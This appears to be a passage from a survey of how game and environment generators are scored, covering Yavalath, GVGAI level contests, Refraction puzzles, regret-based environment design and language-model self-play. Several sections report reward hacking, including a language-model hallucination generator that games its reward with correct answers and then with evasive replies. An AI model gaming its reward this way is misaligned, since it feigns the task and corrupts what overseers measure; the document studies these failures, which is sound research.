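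In *Evolutionary Game Design*, Browne reports that Ludi started from 79 existing games and produced 1,389 valid new ones, of which 19 (about 1.4%) were playable. Ludi scored the playable games on measures that Browne had already compared with people's ratings, so the criterion drew on human judgement as well as self-play.

*Cameron Browne's "Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games"* (Nathan, 2018) reports that players liked a game called Ndengrod best and Yavalath second. In Yavalath, four in a row wins but three in a row loses. A player can therefore threaten to make four at a point where the opponent's only block would complete a losing three. Yavalath went on sale, and the article version of *Evolutionary Game Design* places it in the top 2.5% of abstract board games.

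This is unusually good evidence that a score based on self-play can lead to something people want, because players judged the games after the search. But they ranked only the games that Ludi kept, so their ranking cannot show whether the playability filter wrongly rejected good games among the other 1,370.

Later systems have also relied on people for the final choice. *GAVEL* (2024) uses evolution with a language model and has experts playtest the promising results. One of its games combines a modified version of Yavalath's ending rules with captures from Go. Arcade games have proved harder to generate. *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL* reports only partial success, with games that had some interesting features but were barely playable.

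### The gap between strong and weak players

General Video Game AI is a research framework with more than 180 small games written in a common language. In its level-generation contest, a generator receives a game it has never seen and has five hours to make a level for it. Nobody can write a formula in advance for the number of enemies or jumps, so researchers needed a criterion that works for any game. A popular choice is the difference between how well a strong program and a weak one play the level.

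The idea is that a good level rewards skill. If a level is trivial, both programs win, and if it is impossible, both lose, so the gap is zero either way. Drageset, Winands and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Level Generators for General Video Game AI*, cite earlier research in which better games tended to show larger gaps. The system *Mortar*, described earlier, applies the same idea to game mechanics. These invented figures show where it works and where it fails:

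| Level | Strong program wins | Weak program wins | Gap | A person wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Rewards skill | 90% | 20% | 70 | 60% |
| Needs inhuman reactions | 95% | 0% | 95 | 5% |
| Too cluttered for the strong program | 0% | 0% | 0 | 90% |

Drageset and colleagues encountered both of the last two cases. Their strong program was YOLOBOT, a three-time winner of the framework's playing contest. One weak program looked one step ahead and the other did nothing. The gaps in wins and points made up five elevenths of the fitness score, and the rest came from danger, interactions and the length of play. Any level that none of the programs could solve lost one point. They had no data on human preferences, so they chose the weights themselves.

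In *Freeway*, where the player crosses busy roads, the search scattered the player's possible starting points among the traffic. Drageset and colleagues call YOLOBOT superhuman at dodging fast-moving danger and suggest slowing its reactions. In *The Snowman*, a puzzle about pushing the parts of a snowman into place, two simple generators never made a level that YOLOBOT could solve. Many of those levels were fairly easy for people but too large and cluttered for the program. A third generator, which could change a level's size and density, succeeded by making small, sparse levels, so its higher fitness came partly from avoiding YOLOBOT's weakness.

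Zhang and colleagues tried a purer version of the idea in Mario, where the weak player was the same A* program as the strong one but looked only half as far ahead. When the judge was the variant that runs for the exit, the widest pit in each level averaged 8.8 tiles, compared with 1.5 when the same judge counted jumps. Wide pits separate the two programs because crossing them depends on looking far ahead. That is a narrow skill, and a person who can see the whole screen may not find it interesting.

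### Solutions the designer did not intend

A solver can accept a puzzle that players can solve without using the intended concept. *Quantifying over Play* (Smith, Butler and Popović, 2013) describes this problem in *Refraction*, a game that teaches fractions. The player places pieces that bend, split and combine laser beams until each target receives the right fraction of a beam. An earlier tool had generated every puzzle together with a solution that used the intended concept, but players could often find another solution that avoided it.

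Experienced designers made the same mistake by hand. One wanted players to practise 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/12. Some learners wrongly add the denominators as well as the numerators and think 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/12, so the designer included two 1/6 beams as a trap. Much later, the team noticed that a single 1/6 beam equals 2/12, so a player could solve the puzzle without adding.

A stripped-down version of this puzzle is small enough to check completely. Ignore the board and let the player combine any of the beams supplied to make 2/12:

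| Beams supplied | Ways to make 2/12 | Does some solution use addition? | Do all solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12, 1/12 | 1/12 + 1/12 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/12, 1/12, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/12 + 1/12, or either 1/6 alone | Yes | No |
| 1/12, 1/12, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/12 + 1/12 | Yes | Yes |

A generator that requires only an intended solution accepts all three puzzles. To exclude the second, the criterion must cover every solution. In logical notation, with p for a puzzle and s for a solution, the weaker requirement is

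∃ p, s: Form(p) ∧ Solves(s, p)

It says that there is a puzzle of the right form and something that solves it. The stronger requirement adds a condition on every possible solution t:

∀ t: Solves(t, p) → Concept(t, p)

Every solution to the puzzle must use the concept. Nelson and Smith's repair of the sealed-off gem, described earlier, meets a weaker condition, because it guarantees that a route exists but doesn't constrain other routes. A solver that always finds the shortest solution shows that no other solution is shorter, so a maze criterion can rule out quick routes, though it can't ensure that the player faces any choices.

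The stronger requirement is much harder to compute, because checking even one puzzle means searching through its possible solutions. Smith and colleagues point out that generating solvable puzzles and discarding those with shortcuts would be wasteful, since the generator would keep proposing variations on an idea that always fails for the same reason. If no puzzle could meet the requirement, the generator would have to try every one before reporting that none works. The designer's trap in the stripped-down game is such a case, because any puzzle that supplies a 1/6 beam and requires 2/12 has a shortcut. Smith and colleagues therefore extended answer set programming, the constraint-solving method introduced earlier, so that one search could handle both the puzzle and all its solutions.

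The guarantee covers only shortcuts that the designer can define. Smith and colleagues do not claim to have captured what makes a puzzle good, and they note that extra pieces meant to hide a solution often make a simpler solution possible. A *Refraction* puzzle is meant to teach one concept, so ruling out solutions that don't use that concept gets much closer to the intended quality than measuring solution length.

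### Changing the judge's playing style

A level can suit one style of play but not another. Zhang and colleagues wrote three variants of the A* Mario program to act as judges: a Runner that finishes fast, a Killer that hunts monsters and a Collector that picks up coins. They evolved 30 level segments for each pairing of a judge with one of five scoring functions.

The levels differed depending on which automated player judged them, even when the scoring function stayed the same. When the function counted events during play, such as jumps, kills and coins collected, levels judged by the Collector had an average of 5.7 coins and levels judged by the Killer had an average of 4.2 monsters, compared with 2.4 coins and 2.9 monsters in levels judged by the Runner. A designer could therefore aim levels at different players without writing a new scoring function for each.

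The danger function, which measured the share of futures examined by the planner that ended in a loss, separated the styles less well. Levels evolved to be dangerous for the Runner were more dangerous for the Collector (14.3%) than levels evolved for the Collector itself (6.9%). The Runner's levels had wide pits, which every style of player has to cross.

Another function, meant to encourage varied play, rewarded events spread widely across the level. One search gamed it outright by producing a level with nothing but flat ground. The Collector still jumped from time to time, and those pointless jumps counted as widely spread events. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving meaningless events out of the score, but someone would have to decide which events are meaningless.

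Fernandes, Jørgensen and Poldervaart (2021), in *Adapting Procedural Content Generation to Player Personas Through Evolution*, measured how specific such levels are to the player they were evolved for. In their game *Grave Rave*, the player protects a base from five skeletons, gaining a point for each kill and losing one for each point of damage to the base. Scores run from −10 to 5, and anything below −4 is a loss. They wrote four scripted players, evolved a set of levels for each, and had all four play every set.

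Levels evolved to be as hard as possible for the "Mad Man", which chases the nearest skeleton and ignores the base, lowered its average score to −7.1. The "Defender", which stays near the base, averaged −0.8 on the same levels, close to its −0.5 on random ones. Levels evolved to be easy were also specific to one player. Those evolved for the "Hunter", which destroys skeletons in their graves, earned it 4.5 points but gave the Defender −0.1. A designer who tested only with the Hunter would have concluded that these levels were easy for every player.

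An average score can also be close to the target when the individual scores are not. Fernandes and colleagues evolved levels that the player should barely win, with a score near −4. The "Shooter", another scripted player, averaged −3.97 on the set made for the Hunter, closer to the target than the Hunter's own −3.21. But the Shooter's scores in separate runs ranged from −7.5 to 3.3, so it lost badly in some and won comfortably in others.

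Neither study involved human players. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that their scripted players may not represent any real players, and Zhang and colleagues assume that more events mean more engagement. Using several automated players with different playing styles can show that a level depends on how it is played, but a designer still needs data from human players to know which styles matter.

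### Measuring difficulty by how much a planner searches

Beukman and colleagues wanted measures of difficulty and diversity that need only a game and a planner. For difficulty, they divide the number of positions that A* explores off the best route by the number of reachable positions. A level with many promising-looking dead ends should make the planner explore more.

A technical weakness of their measure is that it can depend on how A* chooses between equally promising positions, as the three small mazes from the beginning show. The table gives their difficulty under two common tie-breaking rules. Under both, A* estimates the remaining distance as the number of rows plus columns to the exit, ignoring walls.

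| Maze | Nearest to the exit first | Oldest position first |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a fork | 1/22 = 0.05 | 7/22 = 0.32 |
| B, a corridor | 0 | 0 |
| C, an empty room | 0 | 24/35 = 0.69 |

Both rules correctly give the corridor a score of zero, unlike a criterion based on path length. But under the second rule the empty room is by far the hardest maze, because every position in it looks equally good and the planner explores them all. A search that maximised this measure could therefore remove walls.

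Beukman and colleagues had mixed results when they tested the measure. They took 20 mazes at each of five difficulty settings from an online maze generator. The measure separated the two easiest settings from the other three but barely distinguished those three. It still did better than a version of leniency based on dead ends, which rated the harder mazes as more lenient. The generator's makers chose the settings, so the experiment did not test whether the measure matches the difficulty players experience. In Mario, the measure did not correlate significantly with leniency across about 2,500 levels. Leniency is itself a weak guide to difficulty, so this result is weak evidence about either measure.

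Their diversity measure is more convincing. It compares the planner's moves in two levels by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer list. Right-right-down-down and right-down-right-down differ by two changes in four moves, so their distance is 0.5. Beukman and colleagues then made mazes with one fixed route and random tiles in places the player could never reach. Compression distance rated most pairs as very different, while the new measure gave every pair a distance of zero. A generator could not raise this score by changing tiles the player can't reach. But two levels with the same route and entirely different scenery would count as copies, which a designer who cares about looks would not accept.

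### Balancing levels for two players

The fairness of a competitive level depends on who wins, so simulation is an obvious way to measure it. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert, 2024) uses a six-by-six map on which two players compete for food and water. A player wins by collecting five pieces of food or by outliving the other. An agent trained by reinforcement learning swaps tiles on an existing map to make it more balanced. After each swap, two identical scripted players play 14 games, and the agent earns a reward if the win rates have moved closer to 0.5. If one player's wins fall from ten to eight, the gap between its win rate and 0.5 shrinks from 0.21 to 0.07, and the reward is the difference, 0.14.

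The best agent balanced 68% of the maps that were not already balanced and improved 89%, where "balanced" means an even score in simulation. If the games were independent and never drawn, a perfectly fair map would produce a 7–7 result 21% of the time, and a map on which one player wins 60% of games would still do so 16% of the time. Since the agent stops once it sees an even score, it will sometimes stop on an unfair map that scored evenly by chance. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and a fresh set of simulated games would show how large the effect is.

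Rupp and colleagues kept details such as the players' health out of the reward, partly because the agent might exploit loopholes in them. In a follow-up, *Level the Level*, Rupp and Eckert (2025) paired unequal players, such as one who could act only every second turn, and the agent still exploited a loophole. In some maps it cut both players off from the food so that neither could win. The reward treated every draw as balanced, including those in which both players lose. Rupp and Eckert plan to distinguish draws in winnable games from draws in unwinnable ones. They do not report how many of their balanced maps had this fault.

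In another of their maps, the agent separated the slow player from the fast one so that neither could take the other's food. This offsets the handicap and leaves a game that both can win, but it removes much of the competition. Whether that counts as gaming the criterion depends on whether the designer wanted a fair contest or only equal chances.

*It might be balanced, but is it actually good?* (Rupp, Puddu and colleagues, 2024) tested a few maps balanced in this way with human players and collected 71 responses. Players tried two versions of a map against a scripted opponent, without knowing which one the agent had balanced, and rated each side's access to food and water and its freedom of movement. Nine of 24 comparisons showed a significant change, mostly for the better. The clearest improvement was in how easily players could move on one map, but on another they rated the opponent's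 food supply as less fair after balancing. When the agent was set to make a balanced map unfair, the 12 people who tried it noticed no significant difference. The study concludes that human evaluation remains essential.

*RuleSmith* (2026) replaces the scripted players with language models and adjusts a strategy game's rules until two unequal sides win about equally often. Four of its authors then played 60 games, which the sides split 32 to 28. That result is encouraging, but with so few games the leading side's true win rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 66%, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary.

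Equal win rates may also fail to give players the experience the designer intended. *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games* evolved fighting games for balance and then tested them in a small user study. The games still scored well on the fitness function when people played them, but the players' experience did not match what the researchers had predicted from it.

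## Experiments that reward a generator for challenging a learner

Most of the automated players in the previous section stood in for human players and did not change during a search. In automatic environment design, the generator makes levels for the automated player itself, an agent that is still learning, and the generator's reward depends on the agent's performance. The levels are meant to teach the agent something it can use elsewhere. Researchers can check this more easily than fun, by testing the trained agent on levels that the generator did not make.

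*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) sets out the problem formally. The developer supplies a game with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls, and a program must fill them in to suit the agent's current ability. The simplest program fills them in at random, regardless of the agent's ability. Random placement is also very unlikely to produce a maze, so the agent gets little practice at navigating one.

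### Paying for failure

An agent's return is the total reward it collects on a level. In minimax training, the generator's reward is the negative of the agent's return, so it is higher on levels where the agent does worse. This should expose the agent's weaknesses, but the generator's reward is highest when the level is impossible. Dennis and colleagues found that such a generator walls off the goal, so the agent gets no reward whatever it does and has nothing to learn from.

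They saw the same thing with a simulated hopping robot, where the generator twists the robot's joints as it moves. For the first 300 rounds of training, they capped the generator's strength, raising the cap from a tenth of the robot's strength to all of it. After that, the minimax generator drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. A developer can avoid this by tuning the cap, but that requires working out by hand how much difficulty the agent can handle, which the generator was supposed to make unnecessary.

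### Regret

The remedy is to compare the agent with what was possible. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's own:

regret = U(π*) − U(π)

Here U is the expected return, π the agent's policy and π* the best policy for that level. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point minus a small deduction for time, and failing earns 0. The agent solves a trivial level every time, a hard one a quarter of the time and an impossible one never:

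| Level | Agent's average return | Best achievable return | Generator's reward under minimax | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax generator picks the impossible level, because 0 is more than −0.20, while a generator that maximises regret picks the hard one. Once the agent can solve the hard level every time, its return on that level reaches 0.80, the regret drops to zero, and the generator has to find a new level.

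Nobody knows the best achievable return in advance, so Dennis and colleagues train a second agent to stand in for π*. Their method, PAIRED, repeats these steps:

1. The generator builds a level by placing the agent, the goal and then the walls, one at a time.
2. The learner and the second agent each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the second agent's best return minus the learner's average return.
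4. The generator and the second agent receive this number as their reward, and the learner receives its negative.

The generator gets no reward for an impossible level, as with the gap between strong and weak players in the previous section. The deduction for time also steers the generator towards the easiest level that the learner can't yet solve. If the learner fails both a short maze and a long one, and the second agent scores 0.9 on the short maze and 0.6 on the long one, the generator gets a higher reward for the short maze. The levels should therefore get harder only as fast as the learner improves.

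Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner's worst regret on any level is as low as any policy can make it when the learner and the team of generator and second agent are each making the best possible response to the other. They note that training several agents together may never reach that state. In practice, PAIRED still did better than the alternatives on hand-made mazes that none of the agents had trained on. On one, its learner reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% after minimax training and none after training on random levels. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each percentage comes from only five training runs with ten attempts each, but the mazes are an independent check.

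### What the estimates of regret measure

PAIRED uses its second agent as a proxy when estimating regret, so the estimate can be too low. If that agent's best score on the hard level in the table is 0.50, the estimated regret is 0.30 instead of 0.60. If it never solves the level, the estimate is zero, the same as for an impossible level. Underestimating regret is the safer error because it can hide a useful level but can't make an impossible one look useful.

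Many later systems do not use a second agent. They draw random levels, estimate the regret on each from the learner's own play, and keep the highest-scoring levels for training. One common estimate subtracts the return the learner now predicts on a level from its best return so far on that level. Another averages how far results exceed the learner's predictions, ignoring the times they fall short. Both estimates depend on accurate predictions.

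The first estimate can easily be wrong. Suppose a learner always earns 0.95 on a trivial level but predicts 0.75 because it sees only the nearest walls. The estimated regret is 0.20, though the true regret is zero. Suppose it also predicts 0.10 on a hard level it has never solved, where its best return is 0. The estimated regret is then −0.10, though the true regret is 0.80. The system would keep the trivial level and discard the hard one.

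Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found much the same in practice in *No Regrets*. They took a trained agent that steers a simulated robot using distance sensors, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They compared the estimates with what they call learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Learnability is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is one half. The estimate based on the best past return showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. The other estimate correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that solved levels often scored as high as useful ones.

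Their alternative is to measure learnability directly. For the robot, the program samples 5,000 random levels, has the current agent attempt them, keeps the 100 with the highest p(1 − p), trains on those for a while and then samples again. This table shows what the systems selected, averaged over training:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by four systems that estimate regret | 0.84 to 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
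| Random levels sampled by the new method | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Kept by the new method | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The regret-based systems' agents solved the levels those systems kept more often than the new method's agent solved random levels. The comparison is rough because the agents differ, but it suggests that the regret estimates filtered out impossible levels and let trivial ones through.

Rutherford and colleagues tested each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels and picked out the few percent where it did worst. They then ran it on those levels again, because some of the low scores were due to chance. In all three single-agent settings, the new method's agents did better on their worst levels than the other methods' agents did on theirs. Its teams of robots also beat the alternatives in a fourth setting. On typical levels the gap was often small. Every method did about equally well on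 average with the single robot, and most did equally well on hand-made test levels in a standard maze game.

One comparison shows that the estimates of regret were at fault, rather than regret itself. When the researchers trained the agent only on solvable levels and scored each level by the agent's failure rate, which is close to true regret when levels are solvable, the results matched those of the new method. When they included unsolvable levels, the same score did badly because it favoured them. Rewarding a generator for the agent's failures is therefore a good criterion as long as something else guarantees that the agent can succeed.

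### Regret that no training can remove

Even an exact measure of regret can reward useless levels. Regret is measured against the best policy for that one level, which may depend on facts the agent cannot find out. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm and no clue as to which. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and choosing the wrong arm loses 1. The agent can only guess, so its average return is 0. The best policy for the level earns 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains. An agent that always went left would have a regret of 0 on half of these mazes and 2 on the rest.

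If the generator can make ordinary mazes worth at most 0.9 points as well as T-mazes, regret on the ordinary ones can't exceed 0.9. Once the agent has learned to guess, a generator that maximises regret will therefore make only T-mazes. The agent has already learned all it can from these, and never practises the mazes it could still improve on. Beukman and colleagues confirmed this using exact regret. Their generator made almost only T-mazes, and the agent did poorly on ordinary ones. When they let the generator blindfold the agent, it nearly always did so.

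Their clearest example has 64 levers, one of them correct. The agent gains 1 point for the right lever and loses 1 for a wrong one, and the generator decides whether to reveal the answer. If the generator hides it, the points are multiplied by ten. An agent that has to guess then averages about −9.7 points out of a possible 10, a regret of 19.7, whereas regret is at most 2 when the answer is revealed. The generator therefore hid the answer. The agent it trained did no better than chance, even when the experimenters later showed it which lever to pull.

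This is gaming the criterion, and a better estimate of regret would not prevent it. Beukman and colleagues instead run the process in stages. Once the generator has settled on the levels with the most regret, the program freezes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise there, removes the levels that look the same to the agent as those, and starts again with the rest. They prove that the worst regret on the remaining levels never goes up from one stage to the next. In the lever game, the resulting agent still guessed when it had to and was right every time the answer was visible. The method requires computing which situations can arise in each level, which is easy in these small games but may be impractical elsewhere.

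They built these tests to expose the problem, and say it has not caused much trouble in the usual benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that imperfect estimates of regret pick out the hopeless levels less reliably than exact ones would. The inaccuracy that Rutherford and colleagues criticize may therefore have been hiding a flaw in the criterion.

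Learnability doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives learnability, p(1 − p), its maximum value of 0.25. The lever game would avoid the problem, since a success rate of 1 in 64 gives a learnability of only 0.015. Rutherford and colleagues limit their score to games without chance events in which the agent either succeeds or fails at a level, but the T-maze meets both conditions.

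### A level generator with a difficulty dial

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (2021), Gisslén, Eakins and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts set out to generate levels for people as well as training material. Their generator builds a track one piece at a time while a second agent, the solver, travels along it. In a platform game, it chooses the distance, direction, height and size of each new block, which it adds only after the solver reaches the previous one.

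A fixed reward would probably lead the generator to one kind of track, so its reward depends on an auxiliary input, a number between −1 and 1. During training, the program picks a new value at random, gives it to the generator and changes the reward to match. The generator is rewarded when the solver gets through if the value is 1, and when the solver fails if the value is −1. The generator also gets a small reward whenever the solver moves closer to the goal and, for negative values, a small penalty for every step. After training, a designer can set the value by hand.

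| Dial | Solver's success rate | Average distance between blocks | Average block size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 6.73 m | 5.95 m |
| 0 | 88% | 7.15 m | 5.42 m |
| −1 | 69% | 7.46 m | 4.01 m |

The dial also worked on solvers that had not trained with the generator. In a racing game, an agent trained on tracks from a simple rule-based program succeeded on 79% of runs at the easy end of the dial and 43% at the hard end. This shows that the generator was not just exploiting quirks of the solver it trained with. It is less certain that people would agree about the difficulty. The researchers played the tracks and noticed a difference, but they did not run a player study. They also call the difficulty "one-dimensional": the platform game gets harder mainly through longer jumps onto smaller blocks.

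This generator earns a reward for failure at the hard end, and when Gisslén and colleagues froze the solver, it built impossible tracks. The frozen solver kept leaping into gaps it could not cross, and the generator kept making them. A solver that was still learning stopped attempting such jumps, and the generator then settled on jumps that were hard enough to cause falls but looked worth trying. This is probably because the generator earns nothing for progress while the solver waits at the edge, and the penalty for each step adds up. The solver's learning and the extra reward terms therefore both help to prevent impossible tracks. Unlike regret, they do not involve estimating whether a level is possible.

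Solvers trained this way also did better on new levels, finishing 46% of runs on unseen platform tracks, compared with 23% for solvers trained on rule-based tracks and 8% for those trained on a fixed set. With the dial kept at the easy setting, the figure was 17%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the variety the dial produced.

Another way to restrain a hostile generator is to limit its resources. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) describes a generator that sends enemy units against a team of four defenders and wins by defeating them. Each unit uses up some of a limited store of energy, and the amount rises steeply with the unit's strength, so the generator can't send an unbeatable one. It learned to place a tough unit in front of a dangerous one and to attack on both sides at once. It used these tactics far less often when trained against defenders that acted at random, because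 almost any attack beat them. The energy requirements keep the contest going, but someone had to set them, as with the cap on the hopping robot's opponent.

### Language models that write their own tasks

The same arrangement now trains language models. A proposer writes problems, a solver attempts each one several times, and a program such as a code interpreter or a proof checker marks the answers. The two roles are often the same model with different instructions. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward for the proposer, with s for the share of attempts that succeed:

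- 1 − s, if 0 < s < 1
- 0, if the solver always or never succeeds

If the solver gets two of eight attempts right, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. If it gets none right, the proposer receives nothing, so this reward already guards against impossible tasks. (*CompassPlay* replaces it with a reward based on where a task moves the solver.) But a solver can have a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 on a problem whose answer it cannot work out. In Python, a program that turns an unordered set of three words into a list may print them in any of six orders, which can change from one run to the next. Even a solver that knows this can only guess the order. If all six are equally likely, its success rate is about 1 in 6, and the proposer's reward is about 0.83. Like the T-maze, this task looks hard but solvable, and the solver can learn nothing from it.

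*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when such programs get into the training data. A proposer writes a Python program with an input, and a solver has to predict the output. The proposer's reward is 1 − s even when s is zero. Normally a gate admits a task only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. Pu and colleagues switched this gate on and off. They also rewarded the solver in some runs for the correct output and in others for agreeing with its own other attempts, whether or not those were right. They repeated everything in a tiny artificial language in which rerunning a program on the same input always gives the same output.

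| Gate | What the solver earns a reward for | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Either | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Off | Correct output | under 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | under 0.01 | 0.18 to 0.38 |

Without the gate, the Python proposer wrote programs whose output depended on arbitrary ordering, on how the computer displays decimals or on side effects, and even a solver whose answers were marked accurately lost the skill it started with. Such programs can't be written in the tiny language, where the accurately marked solver stayed near its starting level. Solvers rewarded for agreement among their own attempts failed in both languages. Within about 200 steps in Python, a solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong.

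Pu and colleagues conclude that deciding which tasks to admit matters more than refining the reward. Their results support this for the rewards they tried, none of which gave zero for a task the solver never got right. Like Sorenson and Pasquier's two populations, the gate stops a high score from making up for a broken task. It also has to be strict. In runs that rewarded the solver for agreement, letting through 5% of the failing programs widened the gap between reward and true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions held up until a much larger share got through, so a researcher watching only the test scores would have noticed the problem late.

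Valid tasks can still be useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The goal was to solve as many of 3,323 given problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one as a stepping stone. The proposer earned a reward only if the solver found at least one proof that Lean accepted and the problem was not among the easiest 30% of the batch, so every rewarded problem was provable. Yet when the reward depended only on the solve rate, the proposer drifted towards long, convoluted statements. Eventually, more than 80% of its statements ended in a chain of alternatives, such as "this or that or that".

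Their remedy is a third role, the Guide, which scores each problem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved target. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the solve-rate reward, so a messy problem gets little reward even at the right difficulty. The Guide is a copy of the starting model, lightly trained in the answer format. With the Guide, the share of statements ending in alternatives stayed close to that of the original problems. That result is partly circular, because Bailey and colleagues had looked for flaws in a long trial run and then instructed the Guide to mark them down. The number of given problems solved is better evidence. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of them than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each.

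They say they saw the decline only because they trained for much longer than earlier studies. A short experiment may therefore make a solve-rate reward look sound when it isn't.

Repetition is the other common failure. *J-Zero* (2026) warns that rewarding difficulty alone may produce near-duplicate or malformed tasks, and adds a format check and a repetition penalty. But *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that such penalties usually compare only the wording of questions within one batch. A proposer can satisfy them by recycling questions from earlier rounds or by asking for the same skill in different words. *R-Diverse* therefore compares new questions with old ones and takes into account the skills they require. There is a separate literature on rewarding content for being different, with or without a measure of interestingness.

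### Gaming a reward, then gaming the patch

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that gamed its reward and then gamed the fix. A hallucination here is a statement that a source document contradicts or doesn't support. The researchers had too few human-labelled examples to train a hallucination detector, so they had a generator write false answers to questions about given passages. The detector judged each answer ten times. The generator earned 1 − r, where r is the share of judgements that flagged the answer as a hallucination, but it earned nothing if the detector never flagged the answer.

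The generator began to write correct answers. A good detector seldom flags a correct answer, but the program treated everything the generator wrote as false, so it counted each unflagged answer as a hallucination the detector had missed. This also corrupted the training data, because the detector would then learn from true answers labelled as false.

Yang and colleagues responded by adding a gate that let an answer earn a reward only if it left out the known correct answer, or if it named a person, place or other entity that appeared in neither the question nor the passages. The generator then began producing refusals and evasive replies, which leave out the correct answer without saying anything false. In one of their examples, the question asks what year an English chemist died. A reply that identifies him as William Crookes and calls him prominent in the mid-19th century passes the gate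 without giving a year. Yang and colleagues wanted a wrong answer, such as "He died in 1905." They added a penalty of −1 for refusals and evasive replies, using a keyword search to detect the former and a language model to identify the latter.

To measure the effect, they trained versions with and without each patch, generated 500 answers from each and checked ten by hand:

| Version | Truly hallucinated, of ten checked | Average reward | Answers that earned a reward, of 500 |
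|---|---|---|---|
| Both patches | 9 | 0.288 | 91 |
| Gate only | 7 | 0.333 | 277 |
| Penalty only | 0 | 1.000 | 500 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.000 | 500 |

The versions with the highest rewards produced no hallucinations. The effect of the gate is clear even with ten samples, but the difference between nine and seven out of ten could easily be chance. The penalty also cut the number of usable answers by two thirds. If the ten samples are typical of the answers that earned a reward, the version without the penalty produced more real hallucinations (about 194, compared with 82), but also many more bad examples.

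The published formula can't produce the average reward of 1.000. Its maximum is 0.9, for an answer that the detector flags once in ten judgements, and an answer that the detector never flags gets nothing. Perhaps the program gave the full reward to answers that were never flagged. That would have further increased the incentive to produce correct answers. The published rule gives those answers no reward, so it might have weakened the first exploit without any gate.

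With both patches in place, the method raised the detector's average score on 11 public tests from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. With a generator that did not learn, the score reached 83.3 and then fell to 73.6. Yang and colleagues did not report scores for detectors trained without the patches, so their results show that the patches cleaned up the data but not how much this helped the detector.

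## Experiments that reward novelty and diversity

A generator can also be rewarded for making content unlike anything it has made before. This reward can prevent repetition, but some researchers recommend it because they believe that pursuing a fixed goal often keeps a search from reaching that goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its fitness function helps guide a search toward it.

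### Aiming at pictures that people had found by accident

Much of the case for rewarding novelty and diversity rests on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues present this kind of breeding as a natural choice when quality is subjective or hard to write as a formula. A user looked at 15 pictures and picked the most appealing ones, and the program mutated these to make the next 15. Users published their favourites, and other users could continue from there. A small neural network draws each picture, taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning a shade of grey. Mutations change the strength of the network's connections or add new parts. One chain of users reached a picture of a skull after 74 generations, and earlier pictures in the chain looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

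In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six pictures published on Picbreeder and made each the target of an automatic search that used the same kind of network and the same mutation code as Picbreeder. Fitness measured how closely a candidate matched the target, pixel by pixel, in brightness and in the change between neighbouring pixels. The search used ten times Picbreeder's population and ran for up to 30,000 generations. They repeated it 20 times per target and counted a run as successful if fitness passed 0.75 out of 1.

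| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs, of 20 | Median generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 965 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 2,320 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | |

Even the networks that reproduced the crescent were clumsy, averaging 26 connections compared with seven in the original. To check the fitness function, Woolley and Stanley also gave the search the original network for the simple picture, leaving only five connection strengths to find. Nineteen of 20 runs succeeded.

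They explain the failures by looking at the ancestors of the original pictures. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, and the user who bred it chose them for their own appeal. A more accurate measure of resemblance would have made things worse, because it would have penalised those ancestors more heavily.

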